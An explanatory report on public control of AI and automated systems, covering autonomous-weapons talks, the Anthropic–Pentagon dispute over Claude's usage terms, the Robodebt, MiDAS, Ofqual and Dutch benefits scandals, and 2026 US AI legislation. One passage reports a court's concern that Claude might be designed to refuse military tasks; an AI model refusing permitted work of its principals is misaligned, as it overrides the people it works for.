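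Polls have found more opposition to autonomous weapons than support for them. The market research company Ipsos surveyed 28 countries around the beginning of 2021 for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and found 61% against using lethal autonomous weapons in war and 21% in favour. The campaign had an interest in the result, but the American poll described earlier also found more people against letting AI select military targets than for it. In experiments published in 2016, however, the political scientist Michael Horowitz found that Americans became more willing to develop autonomous weapons when they learned that other countries or armed groups were doing so.

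Governments' votes look even more decisive than the polls. The UN General Assembly adopted resolutions expressing concern about autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4 in 2023 and 166 to 3 in 2024. In October 2026, 163 states in the Assembly's disarmament committee supported a text calling for negotiations on an instrument, according to a Red Cross statement in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

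Rules on autonomous weapons would come from the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single objector can block a proposal that all the others support. They have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years.

Before the convention's review conference in November 2026, a group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument, but not on whether it should be binding. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed formal negotiations on a binding one, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the US, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal. Russia's procedural objections forced the cancellation of several formal meetings, according to The News International's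 *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The delegates agreed to spend two more years developing an instrument, which may or may not be binding.

The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and noted that a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Both descriptions are fair, because the members had never before agreed to develop an instrument, but the UN secretary-general had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026.

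Supporters could avoid the veto by writing a treaty outside the convention, without the objectors, as governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. But the US, Russia and China never joined either of those treaties, and a ban on autonomous weapons without these countries would not cover many of the armies most able to build such weapons.

### What the Pentagon requires

American policy doesn't require a human to approve each strike. The 2023 version of Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander might exercise that judgment by choosing the weapon, the area and how long it may operate there, and then let it carry out individual attacks without further approval.

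The directive also requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces use them. Developers must test the weapons under realistic conditions, and the people using them must follow the laws of war. Some systems are exempt from the review, including certain defensive weapons that an operator supervises, and the deputy secretary can waive it when a military need is urgent. These are real checks, but the department applies them to itself and can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress.

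### Anthropic and the Defense Department

In 2026 one supplier, Anthropic, tried to hold the department to a stricter limit. Its terms for military use of its AI model, Claude, had always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these terms and could not see how the department used the model. In autumn 2025 the department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but refused to allow either of the two prohibited uses.

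Anthropic's chief executive gave the company's reasons on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). AP reported that the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, restated the military's position on social media the same day. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a statement the next day.

| Issue | Anthropic | Defense Department |
|---|---|---|
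| Autonomous weapons | They may prove critical one day, but today's AI isn't reliable enough | It does not want AI weapons that operate without human involvement |
| Surveillance | The law hasn't caught up with what AI can do with data the government may already buy | Mass surveillance of Americans is illegal, and it has no interest in it |
| Who sets limits | The military makes military decisions, but the company won't supply these two uses | No company may restrict lawful use or hold a veto over operations |

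The two sides' public statements about the weapons themselves were similar, but they disagreed about whether a supplier could write the limit into a contract. The word "lawful" was a weak substitute for that limit, because the department's policy permits some weapons that attack without a human approving the strike.

When Anthropic refused to give way, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. A few hours later, Hegseth and Anthropic's rival OpenAI announced an agreement in principle, according to Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had received guarantees against the same two uses, though observers doubted how firm they were.

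Two courts then reached different results under different laws. In August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. The judge found no sign that officials really feared sabotage, since they had kept negotiating with the company after calling it a threat. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but held that the department could reasonably fear the company would design Claude to refuse military tasks, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The dissenting judge said that honest, openly declared restrictions were not the kind of risk the law covered.

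In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks it probably will, because it has reversed several rulings that favoured the government since 2018. The department has not softened its position. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, said on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk because its terms ruled out things the military needs, such as weapons development (Freedom Bunker, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

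Public demand played only an indirect part in this dispute. Anthropic gave its own values and Claude's unreliability as its reasons, but the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists court filings supporting it from many outsiders, including retired officers, Catholic theologians and employees of OpenAI and Google. The department has a reasonable democratic argument, which is that voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. In Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, insisted that control of the military belongs to the commander-in-chief. Someone who wants human control over weapons could agree with him about who should set the limits and still want the limits Anthropic asked for, but they would then have to get them from Congress, which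 has not required a human to approve each strike.

### Secrecy, rivalry and speed

Secrecy weakens public control over both kinds of weapons, but especially over autonomous ones. Satellites can photograph a missile silo but not the setting that determines whether a drone waits for approval, and the damage from a strike doesn't show whether a human approved it. Anews notes that public information doesn't always establish how far humans were involved in particular attacks. Planning can be just as secret. IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026) reported that in November 2026 a federal judge described Project Meridian, a Pentagon panel on future military technology, as "entirely opaque and closed to the public". But the judge ordered the panel's records preserved, so a lawsuit can sometimes recover part of what the public loses to secrecy.

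Rivalry between states has had opposite effects on the two kinds of weapon. Nuclear rivals share an interest in preventing an accidental war, and neither gains much by letting a machine launch its missiles. With autonomous drones, an army that keeps a human in the loop may lose to one that doesn't. Rivalry can also weaken existing bans. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided in 2025 to leave the landmine treaty because they feared Russia. Courts also become more cautious in wartime. The Washington appeals court cited the active military conflict when it refused in April to suspend Anthropic's designation. But rivalry doesn't always make states oppose limits. Ukraine, which needs autonomous drones more than almost any other country, was among the states that supported or would accept a protocol on them, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної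 зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

Speed is the hardest of the three to overcome, because no vote or disclosure can give an operator more time. Since around 1980, warships have carried guns that can automatically shoot down incoming missiles. Few people have protested, presumably because the targets are missiles and a sailor who had to approve each shot would be too late. Jamming has a similar effect in Ukraine, where a drone that loses contact with its pilot must either abandon the attack or finish it without human control.

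Even when a human can decide whether a weapon fires, they may have too little time to make that decision properly. In March 2003, during the Iraq war, an American Patriot missile battery mistook a British Tornado jet for an enemy missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. The battery's human operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

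## How quickly can the public stop an automated system that does harm?

The public can't intervene in a decision that takes a minute, but government agencies often run automated systems for months or years, which gives people time to notice the harm and object. England, Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands each withdrew such a system after it had harmed thousands of people. Withdrawing the system took four days in England and more than six years in the Netherlands.

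### School grades in England

In spring 2020 the British government cancelled school exams in England because of Covid-19. Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, told the exam regulator, Ofqual, to keep the distribution of grades similar to that of earlier years, according to the Economics Observatory. Teachers sent in a grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject. Ofqual's statistical model then adjusted the grades using each school's past results, as the education magazine Tes explained.

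In a large class, the ranking and the school's record counted for much more than the teacher's grade. If a school rarely produced a top grade in chemistry, its second-best chemist was unlikely to get one, however good she was. Pupils in very small classes kept their teachers' grades, which helped private schools. Teachers supplied the information, but nobody had to look at a pupil's work before the model lowered a grade.

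Warnings about the system came before any pupil got a result. Robert Halfon (2020), who chaired Parliament's education committee, cited a May survey of about 19,000 school staff in which only 39% expected the system to be fair to everyone. His committee warned in July that the system could be unfair to disadvantaged pupils. Halfon later complained that Ofqual had "serious doubts" of its own but "chose to carry on", according to The Independent's *Ofqual ‘chose to carry on’ despite concerns over exam results algorithm*.

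On 13 August, two days after Scotland dropped a similar system, students received their A-level results, which decide university places. Nearly 40% of the grades were lower than the ones their teachers had submitted, and students protested outside the education department. On 15 August Ofqual published rules for appeals based on mock exams and then withdrew them, as MPs noted at a UK Parliament committee hearing. On 17 August the government and Ofqual backed down and gave students their teachers' grades unless the calculated ones were higher.

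Nobody can say how many of the lowered grades were wrong, because there were no exam results to compare them with. Teachers had also been generous, and once their grades counted, the share of A-levels at A or above rose from about a quarter in 2019 to well over a third. The reversal ended an obvious unfairness, but it replaced the model with teachers' judgements, which Halfon's committee had also warned might be biased.

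### Debts from averages in Australia

Australia began its Robodebt scheme in July 2015 to recover welfare overpayments. People on benefits report their earnings every fortnight, because each payment depends on what they earned in that fortnight. The scheme's software took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the person had to explain the difference or repay a debt.

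Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims a benefit for the second half. To keep the sums simple, say the benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 in that fortnight.

| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
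| Benefit she received | A$0 | A$550 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | A$0 | A$550 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | (not claimed) | A$100 |

She received exactly what she was entitled to. But the software calculates that she should have received only A$100 in each of the last 13 fortnights, so it reports an overpayment of A$5,850 (13 × A$450). Averaging would have given the right answer if she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, but it fails for casual workers and for students, whose academic year doesn't match the tax year. According to Austaxpolicy, an Australian tax policy blog, the country had changed its welfare law more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage people on benefits to take part-time and casual work.

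Before Robodebt, officials investigated such discrepancies themselves, often by contacting employers. The scheme left this work to recipients, who sometimes needed payslips from years earlier. By Christmas 2016 it was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*.

Justice Beach (2026) recorded in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* that the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered A$751 million. Debts based only on averaging had no legal basis, but when officials recalculated the debts properly, some recipients turned out to owe at least as much as the government had taken from them.

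In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers in the social services department warned that averaging might not comply with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet didn't mention averaging. By the end of 2016 the scheme was a national scandal, and in January 2017 the government paused it to make improvements. In April the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, reported that the scheme was consistent with the law, and it resumed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman.

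Tribunals repeatedly rejected debts based on averaging, but each ruling helped only the person who had appealed. The department could also avoid a test case by conceding. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the department reduced it to zero. Her lawyers then brought another case, for Deanna Amato, and in September the government's Solicitor-General advised that parts of the averaging process were unlawful. On 19 November the government announced that it would stop relying on averages alone. Eight days later it consented to court orders in the Amato case, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Services Australia*.

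### The same mistake in Michigan

Michigan had already made a similar error. In late 2013 its unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a computer system that looked for fraud by comparing claims with employers' records. When it found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account that people no longer checked after finding work. If they didn't answer in time, MiDAS could rule that they had committed fraud without a human looking at the case. It then added penalties of up to four times the alleged overpayment.

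Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases as fraud by mid-2015, and that the state reviewed some of those the computer had decided alone and found that 93% were wrong. The state then reviewed cases in which staff had played some part, and reversed 6,872 of the first 14,454, or 47.5%, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

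In 72% of those reversals, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a quarter and concluded that they had been working while claiming. It now reversed such a finding unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which many employers didn't do. Some of the reversals therefore show only that the agency couldn't prove fraud, not that the claimant was honest. Staff involvement was associated with far fewer errors, though the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. Even with staff involved, the process wrongly accused nearly half of the people it found guilty, which is still dreadful.

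In 2015 local journalists reported false accusations. That April the United Auto Workers union, a legal charity and several claimants sued the agency in federal court. In August the agency stopped using the computer to decide fraud cases. The US Department of Labor also barred the use of averaged wages to prove that somebody had been working.

### Human checkers in the Netherlands

In the Dutch childcare-benefit scandal, by contrast, people took part in the decisions throughout. From 2013 the tax authority used a self-learning model to pick out suspicious applications, which staff then checked by hand. *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of an inquiry by the Dutch House of Representatives, states that the model treated applicants differently depending on whether they were Dutch citizens. The authority also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because it suspected the childcare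 agency they used. Its managers described these groups as 80% guilty and 20% innocent without any data to support the figures, and nobody has measured the real error rate.

The harshest part was a rule that staff enforced, and a human checker who applied it correctly would still have ruined families. Under this "all or nothing" rule, the authority reclaimed the entire year's benefit if parents had missed a signature or part of their own contribution. Suppose childcare costs €10,000 a year, of which the state pays €9,000, and the parents fall €200 short on their €1,000 share. A proportionate correction would be €180, but the rule required them to repay €9,000, or €375 a month for two years. The authority refused an easier repayment plan to anyone it considered grossly negligent.

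In 2004 the government's legal advisers recommended a clause allowing exceptions in extreme cases. Ministers rejected it, in effect because they wanted the benefits office to run like a machine. From 2013, ministers received reports of families facing huge repayments. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised how 232 families had been treated, but the government regarded this as an isolated case. The responsible minister told parliament there was no evidence of unnecessary suffering, an answer he later described under oath as idiotic.

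For years the country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing approach. The court changed its position in October 2019, and the government introduced proportionate repayments on 25 December.

### Why days in one case and years in the others

| System | First warning | First harm | Withdrawal | Time from harm to withdrawal | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| England, grades | By May 2020, before results | 13 August 2020 | 17 August 2020 | 4 days | A large share of that year's A-level students |
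| Michigan, MiDAS | By spring 2015 | Late 2013 | August 2015 | Just under 2 years | About 40,000 |
| Australia, Robodebt | Late 2014, before launch | July 2015 | November 2019 | More than 4 years | About 433,000 |
| Netherlands, benefit checks | 2004, before launch | By 2013 | December 2019 | More than 6 years | Tens of thousands of parents |

England's students got their results on the same morning and could see within hours that thousands of others were angry too. The debt and fraud notices went out one at a time over months or years, so recipients couldn't tell from their letters how many other people had received one, and many probably thought they had made a mistake on a form.

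The students also had powerful allies, including parents, head teachers and the government's own MPs, and nobody suspected them of wrongdoing. The other three systems were used to accuse people of fraud or of taking money they weren't owed. Australia's social services minister, Scott Morrison, had promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". Dutch politicians were responding to a Bulgarian gang that had claimed benefits using false addresses. The Dutch inquiry found that society at large, as well as politicians, had wanted to prevent fraud, so public demand helped to create the system as well as to end it.

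Whether officials wanted to stop the system mattered more than who had the authority to do so. Ofqual's chair told MPs that the regulator had the final say over the grading algorithm, according to Robert Halfon, but in practice a handful of people could settle the matter over a weekend. Australian ministers could have ended Robodebt just as quickly, and did pause it in January 2017. But the budget package that contained the scheme was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years, whereas giving students higher grades cost the Treasury little. The Dutch benefits office also had to recover the €25 million it received for extra checks by awarding less in benefits. Two ministries shared responsibility there, and when tax officials proposed a milder rule in 2014, officials at the other ministry didn't want it and neither minister insisted on it.

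In Australia and Michigan, the burden of proof fell on individuals, which made the harm harder to see from inside the agencies. A person who didn't answer a letter could end up with a debt or a finding of fraud. The agency could then count a false accusation as money saved unless the victim overturned it. Justice Murphy (2021), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, noted that many of the people affected were vulnerable and poorly equipped to challenge the government. England's students did not have to prove anything individually, because the government could switch everyone to the teachers' existing grades at once.

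Four cases can't show which of these conditions matters most, especially since England had all of them. But Robodebt shows that publicity isn't enough to stop a system quickly, since the scheme continued for nearly three years after it became national news. Michigan suggests that outside help can make up for the victims' low standing. Its claimants were also accused of fraud, but they had a union's support, a federal court to sue in and a federal department that could overrule the state's method. The times in the table are probably shorter than is typical for harmful systems, because the table can't include systems that nobody has exposed.

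### Protest, lawsuits and inquiries

Protest worked fastest, but it needed thousands of people with the same complaint on the same day. Lawsuits were slower but could help people who would never have protested in large numbers. Even one claimant with a good lawyer could force the Australian government to ask whether its scheme was legal. But courts can also prolong the harm. In the Netherlands, they ruled in officials' favour for years, and the officials took those rulings as proof that they had no other choice.

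The major inquiries came too late to stop the systems. Michigan's auditor reported in 2016, the year after the automatic fraud findings ended. The Dutch parliament began its inquiry in 2020, and Australia set up its Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme in 2022, almost three years after the scheme ended. The one official investigation that might have ended Robodebt early led to it running for another two and a half years.

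Inquiries did more for accountability and compensation. Australia's class action was filed on the day the government announced the change, so its outcome can't have caused the withdrawal. The case settled for A$112 million in 2021. The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had never seen, which led to a second settlement in 2026, with up to A$475 million more in compensation. In the Netherlands, the inquiry's findings led the whole cabinet to resign in January 2021 (DutchNews.nl, 2023).

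### What a reversal can't undo

Governments could correct much of this harm because it consisted of numbers in a database. England replaced the grades. Michigan began refunding more than $20.8 million in 2017, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). Australia agreed in May 2020 to refund or cancel 470,000 debts.

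Other losses were permanent. Justice Beach wrote that many deaths connected to a Robodebt had been documented, and the new settlement compensates close relatives and partners who became mentally ill as a result. Most people whose money the government took can choose a fixed payment of A$1,750. Those who ask for an individual assessment may have to wait until July 2028, thirteen years after the scheme began. NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people” & failed the public* (2024) reported that hundreds of children in the Netherlands were taken from their parents' homes. DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) reported that one couple who testified to a later inquiry were still trying to get their children back that year.

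The public can therefore end a harm that it can see and that a government can reverse, but only after the damage is done. Lawyers, MPs and official advisers gave warnings before the harm in three of the four cases, but none of these warnings stopped the launch. Even the four days England took would be far too long for a system that could do something irreversible on its first day.

### Did the scandals deter later systems?

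A scandal may also restrain systems that nobody has built yet, because ministers who remember Robodebt may reject the next such proposal. There is some evidence for this. When the British government cancelled exams again in 2021, Williamson promised to trust teachers instead of algorithms. Amsterdam spent years trying to build a fairer model for checking welfare applications, but abandoned it after a 2023 test showed that it was still biased.

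Michigan also changed its practice, and since August 2015 only trained staff have been allowed to decide that somebody committed fraud. But the agency kept the MiDAS software for years, and in December 2023 its director, Julia Dale (2023), was still describing work on a $78 million replacement. Human review also created delays. In December 2022 the agency had about 800,000 open fraud investigations and hadn't paid the claims in nearly 80% of them, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential, which belongs to a free-market think tank. Many of those claims may have been fraudulent, since criminals targeted unemployment funds during the pandemic, but honest claimants in the queue had to wait as well.

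The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is less encouraging. In March 2026 Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission said that the government had carried out the Royal Commission's recommendations on the budget process and on how agencies respond to the Ombudsman. Those changes should make it harder for officials to mislead Cabinet, but they don't govern automation. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* noted that the Royal Commission had asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation. In August 2025 the Ombudsman found that another partly automated system had unlawfully cancelled the payments of 964 jobseekers between 2022 and 2024, well after Robodebt had ended.

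Dutch agencies were slow to learn from each other. The office that pays student grants kept using a discriminatory risk profile to look for fraud until 2023, more than two years after the cabinet resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. In Britain, the tax authority suspended child benefit for about 23,500 claimants in 2025 because travel records suggested they had left the country and not returned. Many had only been on holiday and had to prove they still lived in Britain.

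Deterrence seems to work best on the agency that caused the scandal and on systems similar to the one involved. Few people would have connected a school grading model with child benefit, though both relied on incomplete data about individuals and left them to deal with the consequences. But the British tax authority apologised and changed its checks within weeks of the first press reports. Journalists and MPs had by then seen enough of these cases to recognise another quickly.

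## Does public demand for control over AI become binding law?

The scandals in England, Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands each ended one system. Restraining systems at agencies and companies that have had no scandal requires rules that bind in advance, and most Americans think there are too few. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that 65% of 1,330 US citizens surveyed in February and March 2026 said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, while 8% said "too much". More than half of Republicans answered "too little", as did 43% of people who expected AI to have a very positive effect on the country.

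In a CBS News poll of 2,064 adults in May, two-thirds thought government policy would probably or certainly fail to make sure AI is used appropriately.

### Why a majority may not get its law

Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) gives the classic explanation of why large groups tend to stay unorganised, while small groups whose members each have a lot at stake organise easily. If a law benefits everybody, people get the benefit whether or not they worked for it, so they have little reason to organise. The book is a work of economic theory that draws on the history of unions, farm groups and trade associations.

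Suppose a rule on AI is worth $10 a year to each of 100 million people and costs five companies $100 million a year each. The rule is worth twice what it costs, but hardly anyone will spend a week lobbying for $10. Each company could spend $20 million a year fighting the rule and would save far more than that if it won.

Some large groups do lobby. Olson argued that people join a union for other reasons, such as protection at work, and the union can then spend members' fees on politics. This fits the train-crew dispute, in which unions kept up the pressure for years.

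Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) examines the effect of *salience*, meaning how much voters notice an issue and let it affect their vote. He compared the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Managers usually got the rules they wanted when few voters paid attention, because politicians relied on managers' expertise and had little to gain by opposing them. Managers' advantage shrank when an issue became salient, as executive pay did.

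In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tested how much ordinary people's opinions affect US policy. They took 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed policy changes and checked whether the government made each change within four years. After they accounted for the views of richer Americans and the positions of interest groups, the views of people on middle incomes had almost no effect. Even when 80% of the public wanted a change, it happened only about 43% of the time.

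Critics dispute the first finding more than the second. Omar Bashir (2015) argued that the statistical test probably underestimated middle-income people's influence. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) found that middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about 90% of the questions. On the 185 where their majorities disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time. Gilens and Page can reply that people who get what they want because the rich also want it haven't shown any influence of their own.

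For AI, the 43% is probably the more useful number. The main opponents of regulation are companies, not rich people in general. American lawmaking also makes any change difficult, because a new law has to get through the House, the Senate and the White House, and opponents can block it at any one of them.

### Congress and the states

By December 2026 Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law. The states, however, enacted 131 of the 1,134 AI bills they considered in 2025, according to the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies. Its president, Matt Schruers, complains that states contradict each other. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that some states require websites to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they would need to do it.

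The industry prefers *pre-emption*, in which federal law overrides state law. Its most ambitious attempt was a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which supporters put into a large budget bill. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Culpepper's theory would predict a defeat like this, since the proposal was simple, widely reported and easy to attack.

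The Trump administration then tried to restrain the states without a new law. In December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force that would challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, proposed a statement that federal rules already override some state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, argues that neither the president nor the FTC has that power.

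This kind of pressure may work even if it would fail in court. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, and the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced the law with a weaker one that relies on notices, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The lawsuits weren't necessarily the reason, because a state may also rewrite a law that businesses find hard to follow.

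The leading bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would impose new duties on AI developers and pre-empt state laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July. Their June draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The bill covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it would require them to report incidents and undergo independent audits. The commerce secretary could also order a developer to suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

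In return, states could not impose new duties of their own on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. Trahan now wants the federal rules to be a floor instead of a ceiling. If the federal law gave a company 15 days to report a serious incident and a state gave it three, the company would have 15 days under a ceiling but only three under a floor. A floor would protect stronger state laws, but it would also preserve many of the differences between states that companies want Congress to remove. Obernolte had not agreed to the change by the end of November.

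### A promise at the White House

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for safety, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. It also applies only to the companies that signed it. A company that ignored it would risk bad publicity and perhaps the president's anger. Those risks matter to a company that wants government contracts, but they depend on how much whoever is president cares about the accord.

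Voluntary promises can still be useful, because companies that have already hired an auditor and set up a committee have less reason to fight a law that requires both. But a promise also gives legislators a reason to wait, and this one came five weeks before an election, when AI had become unpopular.

### What voters did in November 2026

The midterm elections tested whether voters cared enough about AI to overcome the industry's advantages. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports an NBC exit poll in which 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. According to other reports of the same poll, the question covered AI as well as data centres. The economy, petrol prices, corruption and the state of democracy ranked higher.

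Public demand to restrict data centres quickly became binding law. Unusually, many voters could decide the matter directly, through local or state ballot measures. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* reports that 40 of 41 such measures passed, including a ban on data centre construction in Ohio.

Opposition to data centres wasn't mainly a demand for human control of AI, though. That article's August survey of 1,000 adults found that 65% opposed data centres in their community. When asked why, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of utilities. Only 13% expressed a general distrust of AI or its makers. A data centre is large and noisy and needs local permission, so its neighbours can organise more easily than people who worry about what its software will do.

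The industry also spent heavily on candidates through super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited amounts on American elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports the results for the two main AI groups.

| Group | What it wants | Spending | Candidates elected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light federal regulation | At least $54 million | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called |
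| Public First | Stricter regulation | More than $63 million | 10 of 17 |

These win rates are weak evidence of influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election. But that count includes super PACs from the larger crypto industry, and Democrats were winning nearly everywhere for reasons that had little to do with crypto or AI.

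Leading the Future's clearest success came earlier, in the primaries, when few people vote. It spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, and he lost his Democratic primary in June even though Public First spent $15 million supporting him. But the victory also lost the group a planned $25 million donation, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped after employees protested. The group also spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, who then came out in favour of state AI regulation.

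Olson would not have expected the side with the more dispersed beneficiaries to spend more. That side could do so because part of the AI industry funded it. Anthropic and its co-founder Dario Amodei helped to fund Public First, so supporters of regulation partly depend on a company that would be regulated.

### What the new Congress can do

Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). From January they can hold hearings and demand documents from AI companies without the president's agreement. Passing a law is much harder because most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats need at least four Republicans. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, including at least 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives.

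Republican support is possible. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI safety caucus, and the Annenberg survey found AI regulation less divisive than the other issues it tested. But even Democrats don't agree on how to organise work on AI. Some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special committee on AI because it would take over part of their jurisdiction.

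Keith reported that, on a panel in December, a Republican legislator from Utah and a privacy campaigner said they did not expect a comprehensive law within a year. Schruers, the head of the CCIA, doubted that whatever passed would be comprehensive.

### Who may fire a worker in California?

State law is therefore the most likely source of new American rules on human control. California already had a law on the most advanced AI models, signed in September 2025. It protects employees who reveal serious safety risks and gives companies and the public a way to report incidents (Governor of California, 2025). It makes developers disclose more, but it doesn't require a human to make any particular decision.

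A separate bill, SB 7, would have required human involvement in decisions about workers. The legislature passed it in 2025, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October. According to HR Dive, he shared the concern about unregulated automated decisions but objected that the bill imposed "unfocused notification requirements" even on businesses that used harmless tools.

The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored a narrower version, SB 947, and a coalition led by the state's Chamber of Commerce opposed it. Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, the day after the White House accord. From 1 July 2027, an employer may not rely *solely* on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If the employer relies *primarily* on one, a human must corroborate the result, and the employee must receive a notice that this has happened. The employer can't use a result that the human can't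 corroborate.

National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* notes that the law doesn't define "primarily". But once someone shows that an employer used an automated system for a decision, the employer must prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. The labor commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law, and the civil penalty is $500 per violation. A company that used software to wrongly dismiss 200 people would face $100,000 in civil penalties, and prosecutors could also seek punitive damages.

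The final law is somewhat weaker than the bill's June text. The June text required the human reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 947 (McNerney)* (2026). Under the final law, the reviewer may corroborate the decision with the same data the software used. The June text also gave workers a copy of their data from the past 12 months, while the final law gives them only a description of it.

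The new law's most important omission may be independent contractors, whom both SB 7 and the June text covered. California law treats most drivers for apps such as Uber as contractors, so the new law probably doesn't protect the workers most likely to be managed by software. It also leaves out hiring and promotion, which SB 7 included, as National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* explains.

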